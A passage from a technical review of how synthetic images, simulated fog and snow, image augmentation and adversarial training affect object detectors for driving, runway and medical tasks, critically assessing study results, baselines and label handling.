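2. For each of these scenes, it retrieves 16 clips from the training set with a similar road layout and similar motion of the car.
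3. An AI agent built on a GPT-6 model edits the first image of each clip by inserting objects or changing the weather. A video model then generates all six camera views.
4. The researchers train the detector on the real data and all the synthetic data collected so far.

They compared this with *replay*, the common practice of regenerating the whole training set from its existing layouts.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP |
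|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 |
| Replay | 0.94 | 41.89 |
| Targeted, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 |
| Targeted, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 |

All detectors trained for 24 epochs, but they did not all take the same number of steps. An epoch with 0.48 synthetic frames per real frame has 48% more steps, so the third-round detector took as many steps as a real-only detector would in about 35 epochs. It may have had even more training, because the formula for each round includes the weights from the previous one. If training continued from those weights, the steps of all the rounds add up. Yao and colleagues do not show how well a detector would perform after that much training on real data alone. Extra steps are less likely to explain the advantage over replay in round 1, because training with replay took many more steps.

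A more serious problem is that Yao and colleagues used the same 150 validation scenes to guide the generation and to calculate the final score. They edited only training scenes, so the detector never trained on a validation image, but the synthetic data was aimed at the detector's errors in the scenes on which it would later be scored. A fair test would identify the detector's weaknesses in one set of real scenes and measure the gain in another.

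It is also uncertain whether the targeting produced the gain. The agent adds new objects, whereas replay repeats old layouts, so the added objects alone might explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues improved detection by inserting objects into randomly chosen scenes. Yao and colleagues ran their agent on randomly selected scenes without hints about weak classes, but they report no detection score for this version. It inserted objects in 34% of its editing sessions, compared with 97% for the targeted version.

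The agent prevented some bad labels by checking its own edits. When the researchers made it plan all its edits in advance, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions left the intended area of the image unchanged. The software still accepted them, which can leave a label on an empty space.

### Generators against simple image mixing

Training on real data alone is a weak baseline for judging synthetic data, since almost every developer already uses some form of low-compute augmentation. *AugMix*, a strong baseline, puts an image through several random chains of simple changes, such as rotations and contrast adjustments, and blends the results with the original. It needs no generative model and very little computing.

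Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, compared AugMix with seven generators on five tasks for a disaster-response robot, such as detecting severe bleeding or a head injury. They had only 362 images of actors with wound make-up and medical manikins, and four hours of staging and photography typically yielded just 8 to 16 usable images. Each method expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class, so none had the advantage of more data. The researchers scored the methods by macro-recall, the average of the recall for each class.

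The table summarises the results for an image classifier that the researchers trained from end to end. The averages are over the five tasks.

| Generator | Tasks where it beat AugMix | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 3 of 5 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | 4 of 5 | +4.2 |
| Img2Img | 3 of 5 | +3.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 3 of 5 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | 2 of 5 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 1 of 5 | −4.7 |
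| GPT image model | 1 of 5 | −13.7 |

No generator beat AugMix on every task, and the generators did better than AugMix in 17 comparisons and worse in 18. The top three in the table all make variations of a real image, while the others generate new images from what they learned in training. The averages are fragile, however. IP-Adapter gained 32.6 points on head injuries, and its average would be close to zero without that task. The validation sets contain roughly 100 images each, so a few images from a rare class can change the score substantially.

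The generated images were also too easy. The researchers picked about 50 of the best images from each of several generators and used them to test classifiers trained on real images with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real photographs. The generated images tended to show clean, typical wounds in good light, which the classifiers could already recognise. They rarely showed the dirty or half-hidden wounds that caused errors.

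AugMix also did better than five generators on a larger dataset of weld photographs. With 500 real images per class, AugMix reached a macro-recall of 80.5%, while the generators reached between 75.4% and 77.8%. Both tests concern classification, and neither involves driving. A detector also has to learn where objects are, and inserting an object into a street scene changes the layout in a way that AugMix cannot. Even so, the driving studies would be more convincing if their baselines had included AugMix or a similar method.

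### Choosing a synthetic dataset before training

Some synthetic datasets improve a detector and others make it worse, so developers want to rank them without training a detector on each. The usual image-realism scores, such as FID, don't measure what the images contain. Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, built sets of aerial images with known faults and compared them with real reference images. A narrow set from the same footage as the reference, such as one reduced to a single class of object, scored better on FID than a varied set from elsewhere.

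Their alternative first sorts images into up to 12 groups by the number of objects and their average size. With C for the synthetic set, T for the real reference set and D for any distance between image collections, the score is

score = Σ w_k × D(C_k, T_k) + D(C, T) × J

Here C_k and T_k are the images in group k, and w_k is the group's share of the real images, counting only groups with enough images in both sets. J, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets have the same proportions of each group and grows as the proportions diverge, so a synthetic set with too few crowded scenes gets a worse score even if each of its images looks right.

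Nam and colleagues tested the score on 20 training sets for everyday photographs and 19 for drone images. In each collection, the best version of the score ranked the sets in almost the same order as the performance of detectors trained on them. The rank correlations were 0.98 for photographs and 0.96 for drone images, compared with 0.91 and 0.89 for FID. The sets had nearly the same mix of objects, so the experiment did not test the fault the score was meant to catch. A different version was best for each collection, so a developer would not know in advance which to use.

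### Runway detection

Aircraft makers have even fewer suitable recordings than carmakers. When researchers in France began work on vision-based landing in 2022, they found no open dataset of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection, 2023) provided one, made up of synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and some real landing footage. One of its tasks tests transfer directly by training a detector on synthetic images of certain runways and then having it find the same runways in real video.

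A detector trained on images from one source may learn that source's peculiarities. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), the second version of the dataset, therefore uses five sources: Google Earth Studio, Microsoft Flight Simulator, X-Plane, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. Together they supplied 115,259 images of about 980 runways.

Mixing image sources created a labelling problem. Labels are computed from the geographical coordinates of each runway's corners, but the public airport database can be wrong by several metres, and a runway's position differs between sources. A label computed from one set of coordinates would miss the runway in another source's images. The researchers trained a detector to find the painted stripes at the runway threshold, used it to correct the corner coordinates, and kept a separate coordinate database for each source.

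Pagetti and colleagues then trained a detector on all the airports and sources and ran it on a real video of a landing in Lanzarote, an airport missing from the training set. They present this as a demonstration and give no scores. The weather also made the test easier, since the video shows a sunny day and the dataset assumes optimal conditions. The follow-up paper, *LARD 2.0* (2026), adds a benchmark for two possible improvements, mixing simulators and training on runways somewhat outside the operational design domain. The benchmark's detection score also gives credit for finding those runways.

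*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) comes closer to addressing the case where a condition is missing from the real data. It combines a few real images with flight-simulator renderings and examines performance at night, which the real images do not cover.

### Medical classifiers in new hospitals

The best-known success outside driving is in medical imaging. Ktena and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) trained diffusion models to generate tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions for a given diagnosis and, where they had the information, for a given hospital or patient group. They then added synthetic images of under-represented groups to the training data. The classifiers became more robust for all three image types, and accuracy improved for under-represented patients, especially on data from new settings.

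Later results are mixed, including those of Kua and Song, who used six datasets, two of them medical. The results of the injury study by Zhang, Hussing and colleagues are less favourable still. They suggest this is because their images varied in angle, lighting, background and dirt, whereas clinics usually take X-rays and similar images with a fixed camera position and controlled light. The generators therefore had much more to learn from far fewer examples. Images of a street at night vary more like those of a disaster scene than like X-rays.

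### What the successful cases share

The driving results look more alike when the training budget is considered along with the gain. The table gives the gain in mAP over a detector trained only on the same real data.

| Study | Gain | Extra frames per epoch | Equal number of steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, copies of the same scenes | 1.0 | 100% | Yes, half the epochs |
| Zeng and colleagues, tripled epochs | 1.4 | 1.5% | Almost |
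| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 3.3 to 3.4 | 50% | Not stated |
| Yao and colleagues, round 1 | 4.4 | 17% | No |
| Yao and colleagues, round 3 | 6.2 | 48% | No |

The gains are only about one point each in the two comparisons with the most closely matched amounts of training. The larger gains may therefore come from extra training, but the table cannot prove this because the detectors and test sets also differ.

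In all of these cases, the generator had learned from real images of the setting in which the researchers later tested the detector. Lim and colleagues trained theirs on images of the two target districts, and AnyR2V learned from images of the junction where its test drives took place. The source of the inserted objects also had some effect. Zeng and colleagues obtained 40.7 mAP with objects rebuilt from several generated views of nuScenes vehicles and pedestrians, and 39.8 with objects from a general 3D generator whose style did not match. Ktena and colleagues' generator had access to unlabelled images from the new setting. By contrast, the GPT image model in the injury study had not been given the real training images, and it performed worst.

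The successful studies also kept real images in the detector's training set. In Lim and colleagues' study, replacing a tenth of the real images with synthetic ones barely lowered mAP, but replacing all of them lowered it by about 10%. The synthetic images usually added objects, viewpoints or streets that the real training data lacked, as the information condition would suggest. The Korean study is an exception, but its recoloured copies produced a gain of only one point.

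These conditions are hardest to meet where synthetic data is most needed. A developer with no recordings of dense fog, for example, has none to train a generator on. Most of the driving tests took their validation scenes from the same dataset, or the same junction, as the real training data, so they did not try to fill such a gap. The Korean study did measure a gap between regions, but the regions were districts of one country, the scenes were in daylight, and thousands of labelled frames from the target region were available to the generator.

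## What happens when realistic noise and weather are added to training images?

A developer with no recordings of dense fog can simulate it. Software can apply physical formulas for how fog, motion and sensor noise change an image to clear-weather recordings that already have labels. Training on a simulated effect usually makes a model better at handling that same simulation, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to real weather. In recent tests, training on simulated snow greatly improved lidar detectors in real snow, but training on simulated fog did not improve camera detectors in real fog.

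### How software imitates noise, blur and fog

Sensor noise comes partly from light itself. Light arrives as photons, and a pixel that should collect N of them will typically be off by about √N. With 10,000 photons the error is 1%, and with 100 photons it is 10%, which is why night images look grainy. The electronics add an error of their own that does not depend on the light. For a raw pixel value s, the total is

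variance = a × s + b

where a grows with the camera's amplification and b describes the electronics. A common shortcut is to add noise of equal strength everywhere, which is too strong in the shadows and too weak in bright areas. The camera's processing later sharpens and compresses the image and spreads each error over neighbouring pixels, so a realistic simulation adds the noise before those steps.

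Motion blur occurs because each pixel averages the light that reaches it while the shutter is open. An object moving sideways at speed v and distance Z leaves a smear f × v × T / Z pixels long, where f is the focal length in pixels and T is the exposure time. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a car crossing 20 metres ahead at 15 metres per second leaves a smear 15 pixels long, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second at the same distance leaves one of 1.5 pixels. Simpler simulations blur the whole image by the same amount.

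For fog, the standard model gives each pixel the colour

I = J × exp(−βd) + A × (1 − exp(−βd))

where J is the colour in clear air, d the distance to the surface, A the colour of the fog and β its density. The first term is the light from the object that still gets through, and the second is daylight that the droplets scatter into the camera. Fog therefore multiplies the contrast between a pedestrian and the wall behind them by about exp(−βd).

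Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility V, the distance at which contrast falls to a fixed small share. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, set this share at 5%, which makes β about 3/V. An older convention uses 2%, and β is then about 3.9/V. The choice matters a good deal for fog with a visibility of 50 metres:

| Visibility rule | β per metre | Contrast left at 20 m | Contrast left at 40 m |
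|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.060 | 30% | 9% |
| 2% | 0.078 | 21% | 4% |

A pedestrian 40 metres away can be twice as visible in one dataset labelled "50-metre fog" as in another with the same label.

The formula needs a distance for every pixel. A simulator provides exact distances. For real photographs, Mohamed and Huang estimate them from the image with a neural network. In a test on KITTI, its estimates were off by more than 25% for about a fifth of the pixels. If a pedestrian is 40 metres away but the network estimates 50, the simulated contrast is 5% instead of 9%. They rejected a more accurate method based on lidar points because it placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which gave those parts too little fog. The fog's colour can also be wrong. Software that samples it from a clear sky produces blue fog, but in more than 2,000 photographs of real fog the average colour was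 almost neutral grey.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so its strength falls by exp(−2βR) at range R, where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient. At 40 metres, with β at 0.06 per metre, less than 1% of the light survives. Droplets near the sensor also reflect some of it. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) describe the usual rule, in which the software replaces a point with a false one nearer the car if the fog's echo is stronger than the object's. They left the radar data unchanged because fog droplets are much smaller than the radar's 4-millimetre wavelength and so hardly weaken the signal.

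### Labels for objects that the fog has hidden

Images with simulated fog need no new labelling because they can reuse the labels of the clear originals. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) established this practice for road scenes by adding fog to photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and keeping their labels. Mohamed and Huang likewise kept every box unchanged. Panwar and colleagues label any vehicle within 100 metres that returns at least five points to a virtual lidar in clear air, and they use the same labels at every fog density. In their densest fog, a car 90 metres away keeps about 0.5% of its contrast and still has a box. Hu and colleagues also reuse the original labels for the weather video they generate.

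The pedestrian at 40 metres keeps 4% of their contrast. If they differed from the background by 50 grey levels out of 255 in clear air, about two levels remain, which is comparable to ordinary sensor noise. At 20 metres, about ten levels remain. Keeping the label at 40 metres teaches the model to detect a pedestrian that the image hardly shows.

The simulation may also show the pedestrian more clearly than real fog would. The formula multiplies the whole clear image by exp(−βd), including the noise already in it, so the pedestrian stands out from the noise almost as well as before. A network can learn to amplify this faint contrast. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the fog has reduced the contrast, and that noise may hide the pedestrian. Developers can avoid this flaw by adding sensor noise after the simulated fog.

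The fog studies here keep such a label and do not compare alternatives, so the following argument about what a developer should do with it is based on how training works.

Suppose a share p of the patches that look like a certain grey smudge contain a pedestrian. A detector that gives these patches a confidence c has an average loss of

−p × log(c) − (1 − p) × log(1 − c)

which is smallest when c equals p. If p is 3%, a detector trained on all the labels reports 3% confidence and raises no alarm. But developers often give the rare pedestrians extra weight. With a weight of w, the best confidence becomes wp / (wp + 1 − p), and a weight of 20 raises it from 3% to 38%. The detector may then report people in empty fog, above all at crossings and bus stops, where p is higher to begin with. In a car, such false alarms can cause needless braking.

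Dropping a pedestrian's label trains the network to treat that pedestrian as background. If the developer drops every label with less than 5% contrast, the cutoff in this fog is about 38 metres. A person at 37 metres is labelled and a person at 39 metres is not, although they look nearly identical. The network cannot tell them apart, so it lowers its confidence for both and also misses some people closer than the cutoff. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that detects a pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 40 has 1.4 seconds less to respond.

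A developer can down-weight faint examples in two ways. One is to reduce only the weight of the faint pedestrians, in which case w falls below 1 and the effect resembles dropping them. The other is to leave the whole patch out of the loss, whether or not it contains a person. The model then learns neither to report nor to ignore faint shapes, so its response to them depends on what it learned from clearer ones. It may still miss faint pedestrians or report ones that aren't there, and training corrects neither error.

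A reasonable compromise is to keep an object's label if a person can still find the object after noise and weather are added, leave fainter objects out of the loss, and keep all objects in the test set. A pedestrian too faint to find in the image would still be on the road, and a test set without such pedestrians would not show that the model misses them. If the model combines sensors, the label should be kept whenever at least one sensor still detects the object.

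Missed detections may be a larger problem than false alarms. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares drone detectors on synthetic scenes with and without bad weather, and finds that the weather mainly pushes the confidence scores for drones below the detection threshold and does not create false alarms. However, the sky is an easier background than a street. A developer can recover some missed detections without retraining by lowering the threshold in bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies separate thresholds for each weather condition and the false alarms they cause.

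### When robustness to noise makes fog worse

Researchers noticed early that making a model more resistant to one type of corruption can make it less resistant to another. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier with and without random Gaussian noise on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested it on Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths.

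| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all strengths | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Average of 11 other corruptions | 45.0% | 52.6% |
| Strongest loss of contrast | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Strongest fog | 51.0% | 39.6% |

A developer who looked only at the average would have accepted the new model, even though accuracy in dense fog fell by more than a fifth.

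The gain against noise was fragile. Ford and colleagues obtained these results by corrupting the images in memory. The benchmark's published files are also JPEG-compressed, and on those the noise-trained model's accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise was 10%, compared with 57% in memory. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. Noise training also reduced accuracy in fog by much less on the compressed files (from 42.9% to 40.3%), partly because the ordinary model did worse on them.

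Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the trade-off in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes of brightness and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail first. A model trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and depend on the broad patterns, which are the ones that fog and loss of contrast change.

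Yin and colleagues added noise from selected frequency bands to test images and compared an ordinary model with one trained on noise. With noise from only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained model did far better. They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a classifier. This shifted the results in the same direction as training on noise, improving performance against noise and blur but worsening it against fog and low contrast.

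To improve accuracy in fog, Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same energy at each frequency as the benchmark's fog. Accuracy instead fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the strongest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest. One difference is that this noise is unrelated to the image, whereas fog fades the image in a regular way. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to the low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of natural images. Mixtures of many different alterations do better. AutoAugment, a set of image changes selected by software for accuracy on clean images, improved results on nearly all the corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested.

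Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a more general rule. They described each image change by its average effect f on the features inside a trained network, and measured how near an augmentation ever comes to a corruption:

distance = min over augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(corruption)‖

Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance between the alterations and the corruption went with a lower error, with rank correlations above 0.6. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur and protects against it, even though the training set contained no motion blur. When they tested well-known augmentation methods on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the benchmark,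 much of the methods' benefit disappeared.

Because the formula takes a minimum, only the nearest augmentation counts. In one experiment, a model handled a corruption well even when a very small share of its training images contained it. A developer does not need to add fog to half the dataset, provided that some of the simulated fog is close enough to real fog in the network's internal representation.

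### Simulated weather against real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether models that cope well with simulated weather also cope well with real weather. They scored many Cityscapes-trained segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores averaged over all 15 simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the ACDC scores, but the correlation varied widely between individual conditions.

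| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are reliable enough that researchers need not photograph real bad weather, but their fog results are evidence against this. The correlation for fog is 0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models. The benchmark's fog is a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, and its brightness corruption makes images lighter, so neither closely imitates the real condition. Even a high correlation would show only that the simulation ranks models correctly, not that training on it helps.

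Mohamed and Huang directly tested the effect of training on simulated fog, using fog that depends on distance. They added it to 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, either all at 150 metres' visibility or at five levels from 50 to 300 metres. Detectors trained on these images beat those trained on clear images when tested on simulated fog. On 1,140 photographs of real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, the detector trained on clear images scored 6.5 mAP, the one trained on a single fog density 6.3, and the one trained on mixed densities 5.9. Each figure is an average of three runs that differed by only about 0.1, so training on simulated fog seems to have made detection in real fog slightly worse. A similar test with fogged KITTI images found no clear difference.

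All three scores are very low, and fog is only part of the reason. The real photographs also come from a different camera and different places, which may have masked a benefit from the added fog. A detector trained on about 800 of the real fog photographs scored 25.5 mAP on a held-out part of the same dataset.

Training on simulated fog might still give a detector a better starting point. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on simulated fog and then fine-tuned them on the real photographs, using two learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.

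| Training before the real fog images | mAP, usual learning rate | mAP, ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| No driving images | 25.5 | – |
| Waymo, one fog density | 24.5 | 25.7 |
| Waymo, mixed densities | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| KITTI, mixed densities | 23.6 | 26.7 |

The simulated fog made the final detector worse at the usual learning rate but improved it by up to 1.2 points at the higher one. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images and set the best results against a real-only detector trained at the usual rate. They also didn't test a detector first trained on the same Waymo images without fog, so any benefit could come from the extra street images rather than the fog.

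In a comparison of 20 scenes, 22 people chose Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog as more realistic than the older KITTI version in 93% of judgements, but detectors first trained on the two kinds of fog did not differ significantly in performance on real fog.

Testing on simulated images can also mislead researchers about which training data to use. Panwar and colleagues found that mixing fog densities improved 3D detection in their simulator, and Mohamed and Huang found that mixed fog matched single-density fog with 25% fewer images. But the mixed version did worst on real fog without fine-tuning. Many studies still use only simulation. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives two reasons: objects in real fog are hard to label reliably, and real recordings seldom include the visibility. Existing test sets are also small. Foggy Driving, the real test set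 published with the Cityscapes fog, has 101 images.

Results are more encouraging for lidar in snow. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) add snow to clear scans in two steps. A physical model removes some points and adds false echoes from snowflakes, then a neural network adjusts the strength of each return. They trained the same detector on different sets of 4,000 scans and tested each version on scans of real snow in Canada. The table gives 3D average precision.

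| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| 4,000 simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| 2,000 clear and 2,000 real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| 2,000 simulated and 2,000 real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| 4,000 real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 |

Simulated snow quadrupled the score for cars, and mixing real snow scans with simulated ones worked better than mixing them with clear scans. Simulated snow was not a full substitute for real snow, as the last row shows. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the same group, reports the same ranking for snow and rain. Neither ranking shows whether a developer with 4,000 real snow scans would benefit from adding simulated ones, because the mixed sets replace half of the real scans.

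Simulated snow worked on lidar while simulated fog failed on cameras, perhaps because the snow method used more information about real weather. Anand and colleagues' neural network learns by comparing its output with real scans from the target weather, whereas Mohamed and Huang took only a range of brightness from real fog. Lidar snow may also be easier to imitate, since it consists largely of missing and extra points. The detectors, datasets and baselines differ too much to decide between these explanations.

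*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also trains a detector on synthetic bad weather and tests it in real weather. The detector beat a rival by 2.7 to 3.6 points on average over six real conditions, such as sleet and heavy snow. Both detectors were trained on synthetic weather, so the result favours one design over the other but does not measure what the synthetic weather contributed.

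Formulas for falling snow or fog also leave out much of what bad weather does to cars and their cameras. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing in winter and paired their recordings with simulated versions of the same conditions. In the real recordings, ice, droplets or mist sometimes covered the lens, and snow buried parked cars. A detector trained only on clean cars with snowflakes drawn over them has no examples of buried ones.

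### Average gains that hide losses for some classes

Even random cropping, which is used to train nearly all image classifiers, can harm particular classes. Each crop contains between 8% and 100% of the picture. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that random cropping raises overall accuracy, but that about 12% of ImageNet's classes did worse with it than with a fixed central crop. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for cassette players and 12 for missiles. Balestriero and colleagues drew wider attention to the problem in 2022, when they reported losses of up to 20 points.

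Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced many of these losses to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network learns to call such images cars, and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the harmed classes by augmenting them less, which did not work because the damage to "wheel", for example, comes from the crops of cars. When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the augmentation of the classes causing the confusion, accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5%.

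They also found that the earlier studies had overstated the harm. Many ImageNet photographs fit several labels, and the original scoring accepts only one. When every correct label was accepted, the average loss for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5% to 1%, and no class lost more than 11%, though 37 classes still lost more than 4%.

The same mechanism could operate on the road, although these experiments used photographs of single objects. A crop or patch of fog that hides the bicycle can make a cyclist look like a pedestrian, and planning software predicts different speeds for the two. The label problem in fog is similar. If enough pedestrians hidden by fog keep their labels, the model starts to mistake empty fog for a pedestrian. Developers can look for such overlaps by checking which classes gain false positives after augmentation, as well as which lose accuracy. *Understanding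 and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) goes further and trains the model to narrow the gap between its best and worst classes.

### Confidence scores and monitors for unfamiliar input

A detector is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 contain the stated object. There is little direct evidence on how simulated weather affects calibration. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that augmentation can make models misjudge uncertainty, while *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) aims to use augmentation to improve calibration. The effect probably depends on how well the augmented data match the conditions in which the detector is used.

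Mohamed and Huang note that real fog keeps people and cars off the streets, whereas simulated fog is added to images of normal clear-day traffic. Suppose 30% of the faint upright shapes in the simulated images are pedestrians, and the detector learns to give them a confidence of 0.3. If pedestrians are only a third as common in real fog, relative to posts and other lookalikes, the odds fall from 3:7 to 1:7, and the correct confidence is about 0.13. The detector is then overconfident even if the simulated fog looks exactly like real fog. A developer can correct this with a modest number of real fog images, because adjusting confidence scores takes far less data than training.

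Augmentation could do more serious damage to a monitor, the software that warns when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Tesla's degradation detection system for its cameras has a similar job. Many monitors compare the detector's internal features with those from training. Training on noise or fog pushes the network to produce the same features with and without the corruption, so the features carry less information about it. Adding simulated fog also makes fog part of the data that the monitor uses for comparison. The loss of a warning is appropriate if the detector has improved in real fog, but if it has improved only in simulated fog, as in Mohamed and Huang's first test, the monitor may no longer warn about real fog that is still dangerous.

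Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 30 of 100 foggy scenes, and the monitor warns in 25 of them. After augmentation, the detector misses pedestrians in 27 scenes, but the monitor warns in only 9 of them. The miss rate has improved slightly, but failures without a warning have risen from 5 to 18. A developer can measure the actual numbers by running the detector and monitor together on real foggy scenes before and after retraining.

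The monitor can be a separate network that estimates visibility directly from the image instead of relying on the detector's features. Simulated fog suits this task well because the software sets the exact β of every image it makes. The network also needs testing in real fog, since it could learn the simulator's version of fog, as the detector did.

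## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

In *adversarial training*, software searches for the changes to each image that most mislead the model at its current stage, and the model then trains on the changed images with their original labels. The changes are therefore tailored to the model, unlike simulated noise or fog. The method began as a defence against deliberate attacks, such as a printed pattern that hides a car from a detector, and some researchers also use it to raise accuracy on ordinary images. In recent tests, it usually lowered detectors' accuracy on unaltered images by less than three points. The protection it gave ranged from strong to almost none, and was often weaker against patterns unlike those in training.

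### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(f(x), y), where f(x) is the model's output for an image x and y is the label. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the training data, δ is a change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes that the developer permits. The inner part looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. One step of training goes like this:

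1. The software draws a batch of labelled images.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss.
3. It moves every pixel a little in that direction and cuts back any change that has left Δ. It usually repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It runs the model on the changed images, compares the output with the original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

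The next batch needs a new search because the weights have changed. Each repetition of steps 2 and 3 takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a five-repetition search takes about six times as much computing as ordinary training. The search finds a strong change, but not necessarily the worst one in Δ, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is safe from every permitted change.

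A simple model shows why faint changes can do so much damage. Suppose a detector scores a box by multiplying each pixel value by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. If every pixel may move by at most ε, the worst change lowers the score by

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

With 10,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 and an ε of 4/255, the score falls by about 1.6, even though no pixel changes by more than 1.6% of its range. Adversarial training therefore penalises a model for relying on thousands of weak features and favours the use of a few strong ones.

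### What the permitted set contains

The label stays the same throughout the search, so Δ should contain only changes that leave the correct answer unchanged. Most research uses faint changes to the whole image and lets each pixel change by at most ε. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε is often 4 or 8 grey levels. Accuracy falls sharply as ε grows. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a classifier of small photographs, trained on a range of ε values, was right on 94.2% of unaltered images. Its accuracy was 89.0% against changes of up to one grey level, 69.4% against four and 48.3% against eight.

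An attacker on the street can hardly adjust every pixel in a car's camera image by such exact amounts, but can stick a patch on an object. To train against patches, the developer replaces δ with M ⊙ δ, where the mask M is 1 inside a small region and 0 elsewhere. Pixels inside the region may change a lot, while the rest stay the same. Training a detector may require a patch for each of the many objects in a street scene.

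The set can also consist of changes to a generator's settings. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, passed each photograph through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens its input. Their software then searched for small changes to that network's weights that made the classifier fail. If φᵢ is the vector of weights in layer i and δᵢ the change to it, the limit is

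‖δᵢ‖ / ‖φᵢ‖ ≤ ν for every layer i

With ν at 0.015, no layer changes by more than 1.5%, but the output can still shift in colour or lose detail across the whole picture, which would exceed a limit on single pixels. A large ν could produce a blank image still labelled "horse". Calian and colleagues therefore compared the images before and after using the similarity score SSIM, and scaled back changes that reduced the similarity too much. On a benchmark of small, corrupted photographs, their method combined with earlier ones had an error of 7.8%, compared with 10.9% for the image-mixing method AugMix and 23.5% for a form of adversarial training that alters pixels directly. The 23.5% error suggests that a model can resist pixel changes well and still perform badly on images with blur or fog.

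### AdvProp: separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Training only on adversarial images makes a model worse on ordinary ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, measured a fall from 81.7% to 78.2% for a medium-sized ImageNet classifier. They suspected *batch normalisation*, a common layer that rescales each internal feature z as

(z − μ) / σ

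where μ and σ are the feature's mean and spread in the current batch. If a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, a mixed batch has a mean of 2, which fits neither. The network also stores a running average of these statistics for later use, when nearly all its images will be clean.

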